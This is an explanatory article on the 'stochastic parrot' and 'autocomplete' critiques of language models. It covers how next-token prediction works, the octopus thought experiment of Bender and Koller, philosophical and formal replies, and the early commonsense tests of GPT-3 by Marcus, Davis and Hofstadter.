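# The stochastic-parrot and autocomplete descriptions of language models, and how their predictions fared

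## How language models work and where the two descriptions came from

A language model is a program trained to assign probabilities to the next piece of a text, given the text before it. ChatGPT and other chatbots run on large language models. Two descriptions of these models, "stochastic parrot" and "autocomplete", spread between 2019 and 2023. "Stochastic" means randomly determined, and autocomplete is the feature in phones and email programs that offers to finish a sentence. Critics who use either description usually mean that the models produce fluent text without understanding it, and often that they cannot reason. Both descriptions are partly right about how the models generate text.

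### Predicting the next token

Language models read and write tokens, which are words or parts of words. In the example below every token is a whole word. The probability of a text with tokens w₁ to wₙ is a product:

P(w₁, …, wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × P(w₃ | w₁, w₂) × … × P(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

The vertical bar means "given". The equation is a rule of probability theory, so it holds for text from any source. The language model computes the probabilities on the right-hand side.

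Take the sentence "The soup is cold", with made-up numbers. Suppose a model gives "The" a probability of 0.05 as an opening word, "soup" 0.002 after "The", and "is" 0.3 after "The soup". For the last position, pretend that only three words are possible: "hot" at 0.5, "cold" at 0.3 and "ready" at 0.2. The whole sentence then has a probability of 0.05 × 0.002 × 0.3 × 0.3, or nine in a million. (A real model spreads its probabilities over tens of thousands of tokens at every position.)

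Engineers long used language models mainly to compare finished strings of words, for example to help a speech recogniser choose between two sentences that sound alike. In lecture slides, Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington and the best-known critic in this debate, describes the later change as a move from "Which string is more plausible?" to "What word comes next?"

To generate text, the program picks a random number between 0 and 1. Anything below 0.5 yields "hot", anything from 0.5 to 0.8 yields "cold", and anything above that yields "ready". If the number is 0.63, the sentence becomes "The soup is cold". The program then adds "cold" to the text, computes new probabilities for the next word, and draws again. Users can often adjust the randomness. *Write With Transformer*, a demonstration site from Hugging Face, a company that distributes language models, has a "temperature"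 setting for this. A temperature of 0.5 squares each probability and rescales the results to add up to one, which raises "hot" from 0.5 to about 0.66 and lowers "ready" from 0.2 to about 0.11. At a temperature of zero, the program always takes the most likely token, with no randomness. So "stochastic" is a fair word for the usual way of running a model, but the randomness is a setting, and the model's original probabilities do not depend on it.

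The probabilities come from training. *Can a Computer Ever Learn to Talk?* (Mitchell, 2019) describes the procedure for OpenAI's GPT-2. The model starts with random internal settings. It receives a sequence of words with the last one hidden and outputs a probability for every word in its vocabulary. After "When it's cold outside, my car has trouble", a good model gives "starting" a high probability and "frisbee" a low one. The training program then compares the output with the hidden word and changes all the settings slightly to raise that word's probability. It repeats this millions of times.

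The quantity that training pushes down is the loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the true next token:

loss = −log P(true next token | the tokens before it)

If the text continued with "cold", the loss in the soup example is −ln 0.3, or about 1.20. Raising the probability of "cold" to 0.4 lowers the loss to about 0.92. If the model had given "cold" only 0.01, the loss would have been about 4.6, because the loss rises steeply as the probability of the actual continuation approaches zero. Over a large body of text, the average loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match how often each continuation occurs. If writers follow "The soup is" with "hot" half the time, the best probability for "hot" is 0.5. The loss measures only how well the model predicts the text, so predicting a common error lowers it just as predicting a fact does.

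### A table of word pairs and a neural network

Very different programs can do this task. The simplest is a table of word pairs, like those early phone keyboards used to suggest the next word. Mitchell's example is Stu-Bot, a program that a young researcher at the Santa Fe Institute wrote in the 1990s to invent paper titles in the style of the biologist Stuart Kauffman. In one Kauffman sentence that Mitchell analyses, "the" occurs five times, followed twice by "laws" and once each by "capacity", "new" and "emergence". The table gives "laws" a probability of two fifths after "the", the other three words one fifth each, and every other word zero. Drawing word by word from the table can produce "The Laws Governing the Capacity to Evolve", a plausible title that appears nowhere in Kauffman's sentence. Because even a table of counts can write something new, novelty alone is weak evidence of anything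 deeper.

Stu-Bot's longer outputs stopped making sense after a few words because each word depended only on the one before it. Longer contexts do not solve this problem. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, there are about 10⁴⁷ possible ten-word sequences. Almost none of them occur in any collection of text, so nearly every row of a ten-word table would be empty.

GPT-2 is a neural network, a program that turns each token into a list of numbers, combines the lists through many layers of arithmetic, and ends with one probability for each token in the vocabulary. The adjustable numbers in those layers are its weights, or parameters. GPT-2 had 1.5 billion of them, and OpenAI trained it on more than 8 million web pages, over 40 billion words by Mitchell's account. Words that turn up in similar surroundings tend to get similar lists of numbers, so training on a sentence about cold soup also changes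 what the network computes for "stew", whereas counts for "soup" in a table have no effect on "stew". The network can therefore give sensible probabilities after a sequence that nobody has written before.

A phone keyboard and a large language model share a task, predicting what text comes next. Henry Shevlin, a philosopher at Cambridge, wrote in July 2020 that "in the most abstract sense" GPT-3, the successor to GPT-2, was not very different from the text predictors in mobile phones. His essay appeared in *Philosophers On GPT-3*, a collection of short essays by Zimmermann, Askell and colleagues. *Autocomplete in Overdrive*, a lesson for students by Bergstrom and West, similarly calls language models autocomplete systems like the one used for texting, though vastly more powerful. Neither comparison explains how a system gets from the input to the probabilities, which is where a table and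 a network differ.

### From base models to agents

OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (14 February 2019) announced GPT-2, a model "trained simply to predict the next word". A model with only this training is called a base model. OpenAI hoped that GPT-2 would learn to translate, summarize, and answer questions from examples in ordinary text. Radford (2019), the technical paper on GPT-2, argued that the alternative, building a separate set of training examples for each task, would be very hard to scale. GPT-3 followed in mid-2020 with 175 billion parameters. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) showed that users could give it a new task by including an instruction or a few examples in the input text, with no further training.

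A base model continues documents rather than answering people. Given a question about the capital of France, it may add four more quiz questions, because quizzes list questions one after another. Amanda Askell, then at OpenAI, gave another example in the collection by Zimmermann and colleagues. GPT-3 continues a text as whichever character the text introduces, so it praises science as Sarah, who likes science, and criticizes it as Bob, who thinks science is nonsense. GPT-3 was trained on text by a great many writers and had no settled point of view of its own.

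In post-training, developers change this by training a base model further on example answers, on human ratings of its answers, or on answers that a program has checked. Nazneen Rajani, a researcher who was at Hugging Face when ChatGPT came out, told Quanta Magazine that one group builds the underlying model and another turns it into a model that follows instructions. OpenAI released ChatGPT, the first post-trained model to reach a mass audience, on 30 November 2022, and GPT-4 in March 2023.

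A post-trained model still produces text one token at a time, from a list of probabilities. But where ratings or checked answers drove the training, those probabilities reflect which outputs scored well and no longer estimate what a human writer would have put next. "It predicts the next word" therefore describes both the training goal and the output procedure of a base model, but only the output procedure of most models people now use.

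A reasoning model is a language model post-trained to write out long intermediate steps before it answers. OpenAI released an early example, o1, in September 2024. Each step becomes part of the text from which the model computes the next one, so it can build on its earlier work. An agent is a model that acts in a loop, using tools and reacting to their results. For example, it might write code, run it, receive the error message as new text, and try again. David Chalmers, a philosopher of mind at New York University, wrote in July 2020 that GPT-3 did not look much like an agent, but that it might be an engine for driving many agents, and those larger systems might then be the right things to assess.

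Because of these differences, a claim about one kind of system may not apply to another. The best-known criticisms of 2020 and 2021 were about base models, so a correct answer from a reasoning model in 2026 does not automatically refute them. Similarly, an agent that multiplies correctly with a calculator does not show that the model can multiply without one. But anyone who applies the old descriptions to current systems is making a broader claim and needs evidence about those systems.

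### Where "stochastic parrot" came from

Parrots have stood for speech without thought for centuries, and several writers applied the image to language models within a few months. In the July 2020 collection, the philosopher Regina Rini predicted that people would soon deal with bots online so often, and so briefly, that they would not bother to check whether they were talking to a human or "an all-electronic statistical parrot". Rini still saw GPT-3 as more than an empty machine, calling it an abstracted representation of what millions of minds had written. Justin Khoo, a philosopher at MIT, came closer to the later meaning in the same collection. Khoo argued that bots "speak" only as parrots do, because they string words together without intending to communicate or knowing what the words express.

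Bender coined "stochastic parrot" in the autumn of 2020. Timnit Gebru, who co-led the Ethical AI team at Google, had asked Bender on Twitter for papers on the possible downsides of ever larger language models. Bender told Quanta Magazine that colleagues at Google kept pressing to build something bigger than OpenAI's model. The exchange led to a paper by Bender, Gebru and colleagues, *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, which appeared in March 2021. Most of the paper deals with the costs and harms of large models. It uses "stochastic parrot" for a system that combines pieces of language "without any reference to meaning".

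Google had asked Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove the names of Google employees from it. On 2 December 2020, Gebru tweeted that the company had fired her, while Google said it had accepted her resignation. According to Tech Brew's *Emily M. Bender Talks Large Language Models and the Future of AI* (2021), searches for "large language models" rose from almost nothing to a peak the following week, months before the paper came out.

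The phrase soon spread beyond the paper. Days after ChatGPT's release, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, tweeted "i am a stochastic parrot, and so r u", applying the phrase to humans. In an interview article, Bender, Costello and colleagues treat the metaphor's "short but influential history" as a topic for educators in its own right. In *Stochastic Parrots*, Bender (2026) recalls following the phrase on social media from the start, at first as a linguist with a rare chance to watch a coinage develop.

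### Where "autocomplete" came from

It is not known who first called large language models "autocomplete", but the earliest documented uses are in advertising. In the launch notice *Write with artificial intelligence*, Hugging Face co-founder Clément Delangue promised that a writing tool built on GPT-2 "will auto-complete your sentences". The Hugging Face demonstration site invited visitors to see how a neural network "auto-completes your text". Neither page is dated, but Delangue's mentions GPT-2, so it cannot be older than February 2019. There may well be earlier uses, since the word was already common for search boxes and keyboards.

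The press took up the comparison the same year. New Savanna's *GPT-2 sure demos impressively* (2019), a blog post of 8 October, discusses a New Yorker article by John Seabrook subtitled "Where will predictive text take us?" The magazine had let GPT-2 continue some of its paragraphs, and the historian Dan Cohen called the result "computational autocomplete" in a newsletter, though none of this was hostile. After GPT-3 appeared, Avoid Boring People's *Doctor GPT-3* told readers to think of the model as "an amazing autocomplete function". As late as June 2022, Wladawsky-Berger (2022), a technology writer, used the autocomplete feature in email and messages simply to explain next-word prediction.

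That same month, Blake Lemoine, an engineer at Google, said that the company's chatbot model LaMDA was sentient. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of neural networks, used the word "autocomplete" to rebut him in *Nonsense on Stilts*, a post that Fortune (2022) dates to 12 June. Marcus wrote that LaMDA does not try to connect to the world: "it just tries to be the best version of autocomplete it can be". Hugging Face had given the same technical description in its advertisement, but without the word "just".

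### Three claims in one phrase

That "just" combines a claim about how developers make the models with claims about whether the models understand and what they can do. *Language Models* (2023), a tutorial for general readers, similarly separates the concept of a language model from the products built on it, the behaviour people attribute to those products, and comparisons with human cognition.

Suppose a model receives "17 × 24 =" and produces 408.

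- **How it was made** is a matter of record: the text, the loss, and any post-training on checked sums.
- **Whether it understands multiplication** depends on what understanding requires. If it requires a connection between words and things outside language, no number of correct products will settle the matter. If it requires only a reliable general method, the inner workings of the model become relevant evidence.
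- **What it can do** is a question for tests, preferably on numbers long enough that the answers cannot have been in the training text.

Marcus's post covers all three within a few paragraphs, saying that LaMDA and GPT-3 match patterns drawn from human language, that what they produce "doesn't actually mean anything at all", and that they are not "remotely intelligent". Chalmers had addressed the same questions separately two years before. He called GPT-3's training "mindless", said its abilities suggested at least a weak form of intelligence if behaviour is the measure, and left open whether it understood anything, which he called "the big question".

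Someone who argues from "it only predicts the next word" to "it cannot multiply numbers it has never seen" must also assume that training on prediction cannot produce a procedure for multiplying. Experiments can provide direct evidence for or against this assumption. Arguing from ability to understanding also requires an assumption, and the disagreement there is partly about what "understand" means.

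## The argument that text alone cannot teach meaning

A few months before Bender coined "stochastic parrot", she and Alexander Koller, a computational linguist at Saarland University, published the reasoning behind it. Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), argue that a system trained only on text cannot learn what the text means, however much of it there is. They were answering people who described BERT, which Google released in 2018, as "understanding" language. Bender (2024) sums up the prehistory in a set of slides as "Interminable Twitter arguments and then finally the octopus paper". According to Michael (2020), in *To Dissect an Octopus*, the paper won a prize at the 2020 conference of the Association for Computational Linguistics and set off another round of argument there.

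### Form, meaning and understanding

Bender and Koller use "language model" for any system trained only to predict strings of text. The term covers base models such as GPT-2, and also BERT, which learned mainly by filling in missing words.

Form is whatever people can observe of language: marks on a page, bytes in a file, the movements of a speaker's mouth or a signer's hands. Meaning is a relation between form and something outside language. Let E be the set of expressions and I the set of communicative intents, the purposes for which people speak. Then

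M ⊆ E × I

so M is a set of pairs (e, i), each joining an expression e to an intent i that it can evoke. "Open the window!" goes with the intent of getting a listener to open some actual window. To understand an expression is to recover i from e. The intent need not concern physical objects. It can be about a bank account, a file system or a world that exists only in the speaker's mind, as long as it is about something other than language.

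One expression can convey many intents, so Bender and Koller add a second relation, C ⊆ E × S, which pairs each expression e with its conventional meaning s, which stays the same in every use. A listener gets from e to s by knowing the language, and from s to the intent i by considering the situation and guessing at the speaker's state of mind. In an example they take from the psychologist Herbert Clark, a photographer asks someone to "do a Napoleon". The listener knows by convention that Napoleon is the French emperor, but has to work out that the photographer wants a hand tucked inside a coat. Bender and Koller don't commit to a view of what conventional meanings are. They require only that these have an interpretation, such as a way of testing a sentence for truth against a model of the world, so C also connects expressions to something outside language.

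Text contains only the first member of each pair. They argue that a learner given only text has too little information to learn either M or C.

The philosopher John Searle's older Chinese Room argument (1980) sounds similar but makes a weaker claim about behaviour. Searle imagined a person who knows no Chinese answering Chinese questions by following rules in a library of books. He assumed that the answers would be perfect and denied that perfect answers amount to understanding, so no performance by a machine could refute him. Bender and Koller claim that a system trained only on form would fail "a sufficiently sensitive test", which good enough performance could refute.

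### The octopus

In their best-known illustration, two English speakers, A and B, are on separate islands and send each other messages through an undersea telegraph cable. O, a hyper-intelligent octopus, taps the cable. O knows no English and never sees the islands, but he is very good at finding statistical patterns, and in time he learns to predict how B will answer each of A's messages. Then he gets lonely, cuts the cable and starts answering A himself.

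At first this works. A and B mostly chat about their days, and small talk only has to be coherent, so O can get by with new sentences like those B used to write.

Then A invents a coconut catapult, sends B detailed instructions for building it and asks how B got on. O does not know what "rope" and "coconut" refer to, so he could not build one. He may have noticed that these words occur in the same places as "nails" and "mangos", and that B tended to answer such messages with "Cool idea, great job!", so he sends that reply. A may well accept it, but only because A reads a meaning into it.

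Finally a bear chases A, who grabs some sticks and begs for a way to turn them into a weapon. O has no idea what A means. Bender and Koller write that O would fail the test here if the bear did not eat A before A noticed the deception.

They also gave GPT-2 the bear question, and it produced "You're not going to get away with this!" A more elaborate prompt, in which a survivalist begins to give advice, worked little better. In one completion, the advice was to punch the bear with a stick and run to the store.

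The story is persuasive largely because O has heard so little, only some chat between two people who had never needed a weapon. In the undated blog post *Polly Wants a Better Argument*, Gyges instead supposes that the creature lived for a million years, read every text message ever sent and heard every phone call. It is then much less obvious that it would have no advice about bears. Gyges adds that models trained only on text can explain how to build a catapult. Bender and Koller had already answered that quantity doesn't matter, since O may listen for as long as he likes. But the reader's feeling that O must fail comes from picturing a small amount of chat, so it cannot support the argument when the text is unlimited.

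Bender and Koller point out that the bear scene also tests several abilities at once, because A needs someone who can connect words with objects, reason and invent. They therefore offer two narrower cases.

### Java programs and photographs

The meaning of a program in the programming language Java is the function from its inputs to its outputs. In a thought experiment, a language model is trained on all the well-formed Java code on GitHub, a site where programmers share their work, with no compiler and no sample inputs or outputs. The model is then asked to run a program and report the result.

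In the other case, a system learns from large collections of English text and unlabelled photographs, with nothing to connect the two. It then receives a photograph and a question such as "How many dogs in the picture are jumping?"

Bender and Koller agree that both tests look "ridiculous" and unfair, and say that this is their point. Someone who knows what Java programs mean can run them, and someone who knows what English means can answer questions about a picture, but the training data lacked what these tasks require.

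Answering the question about dogs requires a link between words and images, which the system was never given. In the Java case, the program, its input and its output are all strings of characters, so a model's lack of contact with anything outside text does not by itself rule out producing the right output.

Bender and Koller also cite evidence about children. Dutch children who chose to watch German television did not learn German from it, and English-learning infants learned to distinguish Mandarin sounds from a live speaker but not from television or radio. These findings suggest that children need interaction. They are weaker evidence about learning from form alone, because the children did not learn from television even though it showed pictures along with the words.

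### What the paper predicts and what it exempts

Several statements in the paper are definite enough to compare with later results:

- **Arithmetic.** GPT-2 continued "Three plus five equals" with "seven" on one try and "six" on another, and on a third it drifted into dialogue. Bender and Koller write that the problem is beyond GPT-2 "and, we would argue, any pure LM", meaning any model trained only to predict text.
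- **Running code.** A model trained only on the text of Java programs has no way to learn how to execute them.
- **Emergencies.** O fails when A needs a weapon. More generally, his use of language "will eventually diverge" from that of someone who can connect words with the world.
- **Translation.** Guillaume Lample and colleagues had built translation systems in 2018 from separate texts in two languages, with no translated pairs. If such systems became as accurate as those trained on pairs, Bender and Koller write, this would seem to contradict their conclusion.

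The paper qualifies its translation prediction in the next sentence, adding that if a model did translate accurately, its argument would imply that accurate translation does not require understanding. On that reading, no translation score could count against the thesis. The paper does not qualify the arithmetic prediction in this way or limit it to models of a certain size, so a larger base model that reliably completed the sum would refute it.

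The argument has broad exemptions. If training data pair text with photographs, or with signs of whether a conversation succeeded, a system can conceivably learn meaning to the extent that the data reflect people's intents. Datasets that label one sentence as following from another may also go beyond pure form, as may a reading-comprehension task used to train a system that contains a language model. The paper says of the reading-comprehension case, "Our arguments do not apply to such scenarios".

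The concession about Java matters most for later systems. Colleagues had pointed out that the code on GitHub includes unit tests, short programs that check whether other code gives the expected result for a given input. Bender and Koller accept that a learner could conceivably learn the meaning of Java from these tests if its developers had equipped it to recognize and interpret them. They call this "partial grounding".

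Gyges applies these concessions to current models. Developers train them on images as well as text, and in post-training reward them for code that passes tests, proofs that a program accepts and answers that people rate highly. Gyges concludes that such models have access to meaning by Bender and Koller's own standard. This conclusion goes a little too far, because Bender and Koller say only that a learner could conceivably acquire meaning from such data, and only as much as the data contain. But their argument as stated no longer rules out that these models could acquire meaning.

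### The stochastic parrot passage

The 2021 paper by Bender, Gebru and two co-authors briefly repeats this reasoning, arguing that languages pair form with meaning but the training data contain only form. It also cites an earlier experiment on BERT, which had done surprisingly well on a test of reasoning about arguments. When Timothy Niven and Hung-Yu Kao added negated versions of the questions, so that giveaway words no longer pointed to the right answer, BERT fell to chance. This is good evidence that BERT had relied on those words in that test, but it doesn't show that every later model succeeds in the same way.

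In the passage that gave the debate its name, Bender and colleagues define a language model as a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" that it has observed in training. The system relies on probabilities about how the forms combine, without reference to meaning. They write that the resulting text has no basis in communicative intent, a model of the world or a model of the reader's state of mind, because the training data never included sharing thoughts with a listener. They argue that the text can still seem coherent because readers are used to looking for a speaker's intent and supply one, as A did for the octopus. The rest of the paper warns about the energy that large models use, the prejudices they absorb from web text, training sets too big to document, and misuse such as mass-produced extremist propaganda.

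The parrot passage claims more than Bender and Koller's definition can support. "Haphazardly" and the absence of any model of the world describe how the program works inside, while the premise is about what the training data contained. A program could build up structure that nobody put into its data, and only examining the program could settle whether it did. The LessWrong post *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots* makes a related complaint, that nobody defined the critique clearly, so it is refuted on some readings and valid on others.

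### Does meaning need reference?

Philosophers disagree about what gives words their meaning, which bears directly on Bender and Koller's premise. Referentialists hold that meaning depends on a connection between words and things, so "coconut" gets its meaning from its link to coconuts. Internalists hold that it depends on how a speaker's concepts relate to one another.

Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, defend a view of the second kind, conceptual role theory. Most people picture a "postage stamp" as a small piece of gummed paper, but it could also be a barcode, a radio tag inside the envelope, or a pheromone in a postal service run by intelligent ants. Nobody has considered all these possibilities in advance, so knowing the word cannot consist of knowing a list of referents. People know roughly that one pays for a stamp and attaches it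 to a letter to get the letter delivered. The meaning lies in the connections to "payment", "letter" and "delivery", so when credit cards changed payment, everyone knew at once that a card could buy stamps.

Piantadosi and Hill argue that because people's concepts shaped what they wrote, a learner may be able to infer the concepts from the writing, much as physicists could build a theory of gravity from measurements of the moon's movement. They accept that a text-only model lacks part of the meaning. Bender and Koller's octopus does not know what a coconut looks like, but people who had never heard of H₂O also lacked part of the meaning of "water", and the word still meant something to them. Piantadosi and Hill consider reference one optional part of a word's role, and they say Bender and Koller assume that it is the key to meaning without showing it.

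The charge is about half right. Some of the counterexamples are terms for things that do not exist, such as an "aphid-sized accordion" or a perpetual motion machine. Bender and Koller's definition allows for these, because an intent may concern an imaginary world. But Bender and Koller do assume that meaning must involve something outside language, and Piantadosi and Hill describe a serious alternative in which much of it does not.

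The conceptual role alternative also has critics. According to *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024), such theories traditionally require sensitivity to inferences and to how concepts combine. Piantadosi and Hill's evidence includes findings that models place words at distances resembling human judgments of similarity, but knowing that "stamp" is close to "letter" does not amount to knowing what follows from having a stamp. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) contends that even theories based on inference need some interaction with the world, to connect "this is a cat" with seeing a cat and with acting on it. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) goes furthest, maintaining that even "and" is meaningless when a language model produces it. That word is a favourable case for Piantadosi and Hill, because it refers to nothing and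 many philosophers think that a few rules of logic fix its meaning.

A second reply accepts that meaning requires reference but argues that reference is easier to achieve than critics think. Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, compare two cases. In the first, ants crawling in the sand happen to trace out "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". In the second, Luke, who has just read that sentence and knows nothing else about the mathematician Peano, sends it as a text message. Luke has made a false statement about Peano (the proof was Gödel's), while the ants have made no statement at all. Luke's word therefore refers to Peano even though he has no experience of the man and his only substantial belief about him is wrong. Following the philosophers Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam, Mandelkern and Linzen explain this by the word's history, since Luke belongs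 to a community whose use of "Peano" goes back to Peano. Putnam's example was that people who cannot tell an elm from a beech still refer to elms when they say "elm".

A language model's training text has that kind of history too. If the model counts as a member of the community, its words refer, whether or not it has any access to the history. Mandelkern and Linzen think the case for membership is plausible but not decisive. (Giosuè Baggio and Elliot Murphy published an internalist rejoinder in June 2026.)

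Even if Mandelkern and Linzen are right, their argument does little to answer the octopus example. They ask whether a model's words refer to things, whereas Bender and Koller ask whether a model can learn the relation between words and things. O's word "coconut" could refer to coconuts, and O would still be unable to pick one out from a pile of fruit.

### What a perfect learner could get from text

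Several researchers have turned the question into mathematics by assuming an ideal learner with unlimited text and asking what it could work out.

Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021), in *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, start from the unit tests. Their learner may ask whether any two expressions have the same value in a given context, the kind of information a line of test code supplies. If every expression keeps the same value wherever it appears, as in plain arithmetic, the learner can always succeed. It goes through all possible strings in a fixed order, stops at the first one equal to the expression, and uses that string's position in the list as the expression's meaning. "2+6" and "8" get the same number because they have the same first match.

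This can fail once values can depend on context. Their counterexample is a family of small programs that test whether a number n is less than a hidden number, which may be infinite. Suppose the learner has tried values of n up to 1,000 and the test came out true every time. The hidden number might be 1,001 or infinite, and the same doubt remains after any finite number of true results. The learner therefore cannot know whether the test always gives the same result as the constant "True".

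The proof is sound, but it supports Bender and Koller less than the paper's title suggests. A learner who ran the programs for finitely many values of n would face the same problem, so the obstacle in this example is finite evidence, not lack of contact with the world. The standard also permits no errors. If n has an upper limit, the learner can find the hidden number quickly by repeatedly halving the range. Merrill and his co-authors expect something similar to hold for natural language but say they have not proved it.

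A year later, Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen (2022), in *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model*, proved a positive result. Sentence x entails sentence y if y is true in every situation in which x is true. In their simplest model, speakers choose at random among the sentences they believe. Then x entails y exactly when

p(xy) = p(xx)

that is, when a speaker who has said x is as likely to go on with y as to repeat x.

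For example, suppose that half of all speakers believe John has one cat and half believe he has two, and that the language has only two sentences, "John has at least one cat" and "John has at least two cats". Speakers who believe in two cats pick either sentence with probability ½. "At least two" followed by "at least one" then has probability ½ × ½ × ½ = ⅛, and so does "at least two" said twice. These probabilities are equal, so "at least two" entails "at least one". The reverse does not hold, since "at least one" followed by "at least two" has probability ⅛, while "at least one" said twice has probability ⅝, because speakers who believe in one cat can only say "at least one". A reader who had never seen a cat could learn from these frequencies which sentence entails the other.

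Real speakers do not pick true sentences at random. In a more realistic model they try to be informative and brief, following principles that the philosopher Paul Grice described, and the test becomes

p(xy) / p(x$) = p(yy) / p(y$)

where $ marks the end of the text. On both sides, the top is the probability of adding y and the bottom is the probability of stopping. The two ratios are equal when y adds as little after x as it adds after itself.

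Applying this proof by counting sentences is impractical. Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen estimate that four-word sentences would require about 10¹⁰ sentences of text, roughly the amount in GPT-3's training data, and ten-word sentences about ten million times as much. A neural network might estimate the probabilities of rare sentences without counting them, though the researchers doubted that the models of 2022 did so well enough. Still, the proof contradicts the claim that form holds no information about meaning. If its assumptions hold, text determines which sentences follow from which, although it does not connect words such as "cat" to the things they refer to.

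The newest result concerns intents. Cheng and Cotterell (2026), in *A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language From Textual Corpora*, ask how often anyone could recover what a speaker meant from the utterance alone. They split the uncertainty that an utterance leaves into two parts:

uncertainty given the utterance = uncertainty that remains even in context + uncertainty that context removes

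A listener who has only the utterance is left with both parts, which limits how often any method can be right. For example, Mandarin speakers can drop the pronoun from "Do you have chewing gum?" and rely on the situation to show who is meant. If "you" and "I" were equally likely in such a sentence, no method could be right more than half the time on average. Cheng and Cotterell put the limit at about 93% for about 905,000 lines of Chinese television subtitles. Reading off the pronoun where there was one and otherwise guessing "I" scored 85%. Decoders using the internal states of six language models, none larger than 14 billion parameters, did not do considerably better.

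This supports Bender and Koller on one point, that words alone often do not determine intent. But three of the six models had also learned from images, and the ceiling applied to them as well. It would also apply to a person who read a single subtitle without sound or picture. The limit comes from what the listener receives at the time, regardless of training. Cheng and Cotterell also count the earlier conversation as context, which a chatbot usually has.

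### From a definition to a limit on ability

Bender and Koller's argument is secure if learning meaning requires contact with something outside language. They define meaning as a relation between linguistic forms and something outside language. Training text contains only the forms, so a model trained only on text never sees what the forms relate to and, under that requirement, does not learn meaning. Gyges objects that this is true by definition and that no observation could refute it. The objection is correct, but it is no reason to reject the definition, which captures something people often care about when they ask whether a machine understands.

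Bender and Koller then argue that a learner who never sees the intents cannot work them out. They describe the messages on the cable as "a projection" of what A and B intend, and say that reconstructing the intents from the forms is hopeless. Piantadosi and Hill use the same word but draw the opposite conclusion, because mathematicians can reconstruct the shape of a process with many dimensions from a record of just one in some physical systems. How much of people's intents and concepts can be recovered from text depends on the text and the learner, so the definition cannot settle the question.

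The last step of the argument is that a system that hasn't learned meaning will fail at tasks. Bender and Koller argue that because people constantly have new things to say, O "would need to memorize infinitely many stimulus-response pairs" to keep up without learning meaning. This assumes that memorizing is the only alternative to understanding. There are also infinitely many sums, but a pocket calculator handles a great many of them with one short procedure and no memory of past answers. A network that learned such a procedure from text could finish "Three plus five equals" without any contact with the world.

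Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues make the same distinction. If meaning is a matter of identifying objects in the world, they write, a system without grounding cannot understand it. It is a further claim that such a system cannot even imitate understanding. Identifying a coconut requires some kind of sense organ, but the answers to a sum, a question about a program's output and A's plea about the bear are all text.

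When a language model adds correctly, Bender and Koller could defend their thesis as they did when models translated well, by concluding that addition does not require understanding either. But anyone who argues this way can no longer use the thesis to predict what a language model will be unable to do.

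## The argument that language models have no model of the world

The stochastic parrot passage briefly denied that language models have any model of the world. Other critics argued the point at length, drawing on the models' mistakes or on theories about what knowledge and thought require. A world model is an internal representation of a situation and how it changes, which a system uses to draw conclusions. For example, a person who hears that a table is too wide for a doorway can picture tipping it on its side, even if nobody has ever described that particular table. *The debate over understanding in AI's large language models* (Mitchell and Krakauer, 2023) reports that by early 2023 AI researchers were arguing heatedly about whether language models understood language and the physical and social situations it describes.

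### Grape juice, a table saw and a bathing suit

Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, published *GPT-3, Bloviator* in MIT Technology Review on 22 August 2020, three months after OpenAI first described GPT-3. OpenAI had not given them access to the model, so a colleague, Douglas Summers-Stay, ran a small set of prompts for them. Most of the prompts were the beginnings of short stories, which GPT-3 continued.

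In one story, you pour yourself some cranberry juice and absentmindedly add a teaspoon of grape juice. It looks okay, you have a cold and can't smell anything, and you are very thirsty, so you drink it. GPT-3 continued, "You are now dead." In another, you want to serve dinner in the living room, but the table is wider than the doorway. GPT-3 suggested cutting the door in half with a table saw and removing the top half. A table saw is built into a workbench, so it can't cut a standing door. In a third, a defence lawyer finds his suit trousers stained but his expensive French bathing suit clean, and GPT-3 had him wear the bathing suit to court.

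Marcus and Davis concluded that GPT-3 learns "correlations between words, and nothing more". When it continued a story about drinking grape juice with "You are now dead", they thought it did so because phrases like that often follow phrases like "You are very thirsty. So you drink it." An intelligent reader, they argued, would instead have considered whether grape juice is safe to drink. They had seen the same weaknesses in GPT-2, and thought a hundred times more training data had helped only a bit. They expected more data to make the text more fluent but not to make the system trustworthy.

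*Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning*, the full test log that Marcus and Davis (2020) published alongside their article, has better evidence for their diagnosis than the article does. It includes versions of the juice story in which only the added liquid changes. At a temperature of zero, GPT-3's continuations had the drinker end up in hospital after bleach, suntan lotion or lubricant, and die after grape juice. Marcus and Davis scored the first three as successes, but the four endings together suggest that GPT-3 was responding mostly to the rest of the story. The rest of the story does hint at danger, though, because writers seldom mention that a character cannot smell a drink unless something is wrong with it. A person asked to continue the story might also have written a death.

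The log also shows that the tests are a poor measure of how often GPT-3 failed. Marcus and Davis designed the prompts to be hard. They first tried them on AI Dungeon, a game that ran on a version of GPT-3, and dropped every prompt the game answered reasonably. Of the 157 tests that remained, they counted 71 successes, 70 failures and 16 flawed answers, but call these numbers "essentially meaningless".

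### Questions with no sensible answer

In June 2022, The Economist published an essay by the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, *Artificial neural networks today are not conscious, according to Douglas Hofstadter*. Hofstadter and a colleague, David Bender, had asked GPT-3 deliberately absurd questions. Asked when the Golden Gate Bridge had been carried across Egypt for the second time, GPT-3 answered October 2016. It also replied that fried eggs typically eat toast and fruit for breakfast, and that a grain of salt dropped on the Andromeda galaxy would break the galaxy into an infinite number of parts.

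Hofstadter called these answers "cluelessly clueless" because GPT-3 gave no sign of noticing that it had no idea. He argued that it has no concepts, only a huge amount of text it has absorbed. In his view, most people ask questions whose answers are somewhere in that text, then credit the model with thinking. No text discusses dropping salt on a galaxy, so the model answers that question with nonsense. If he was right, a model like GPT-3 should do well where text supplies the answer, fail where a question stretches concepts past the point of making sense, and be unable to tell the two cases apart.

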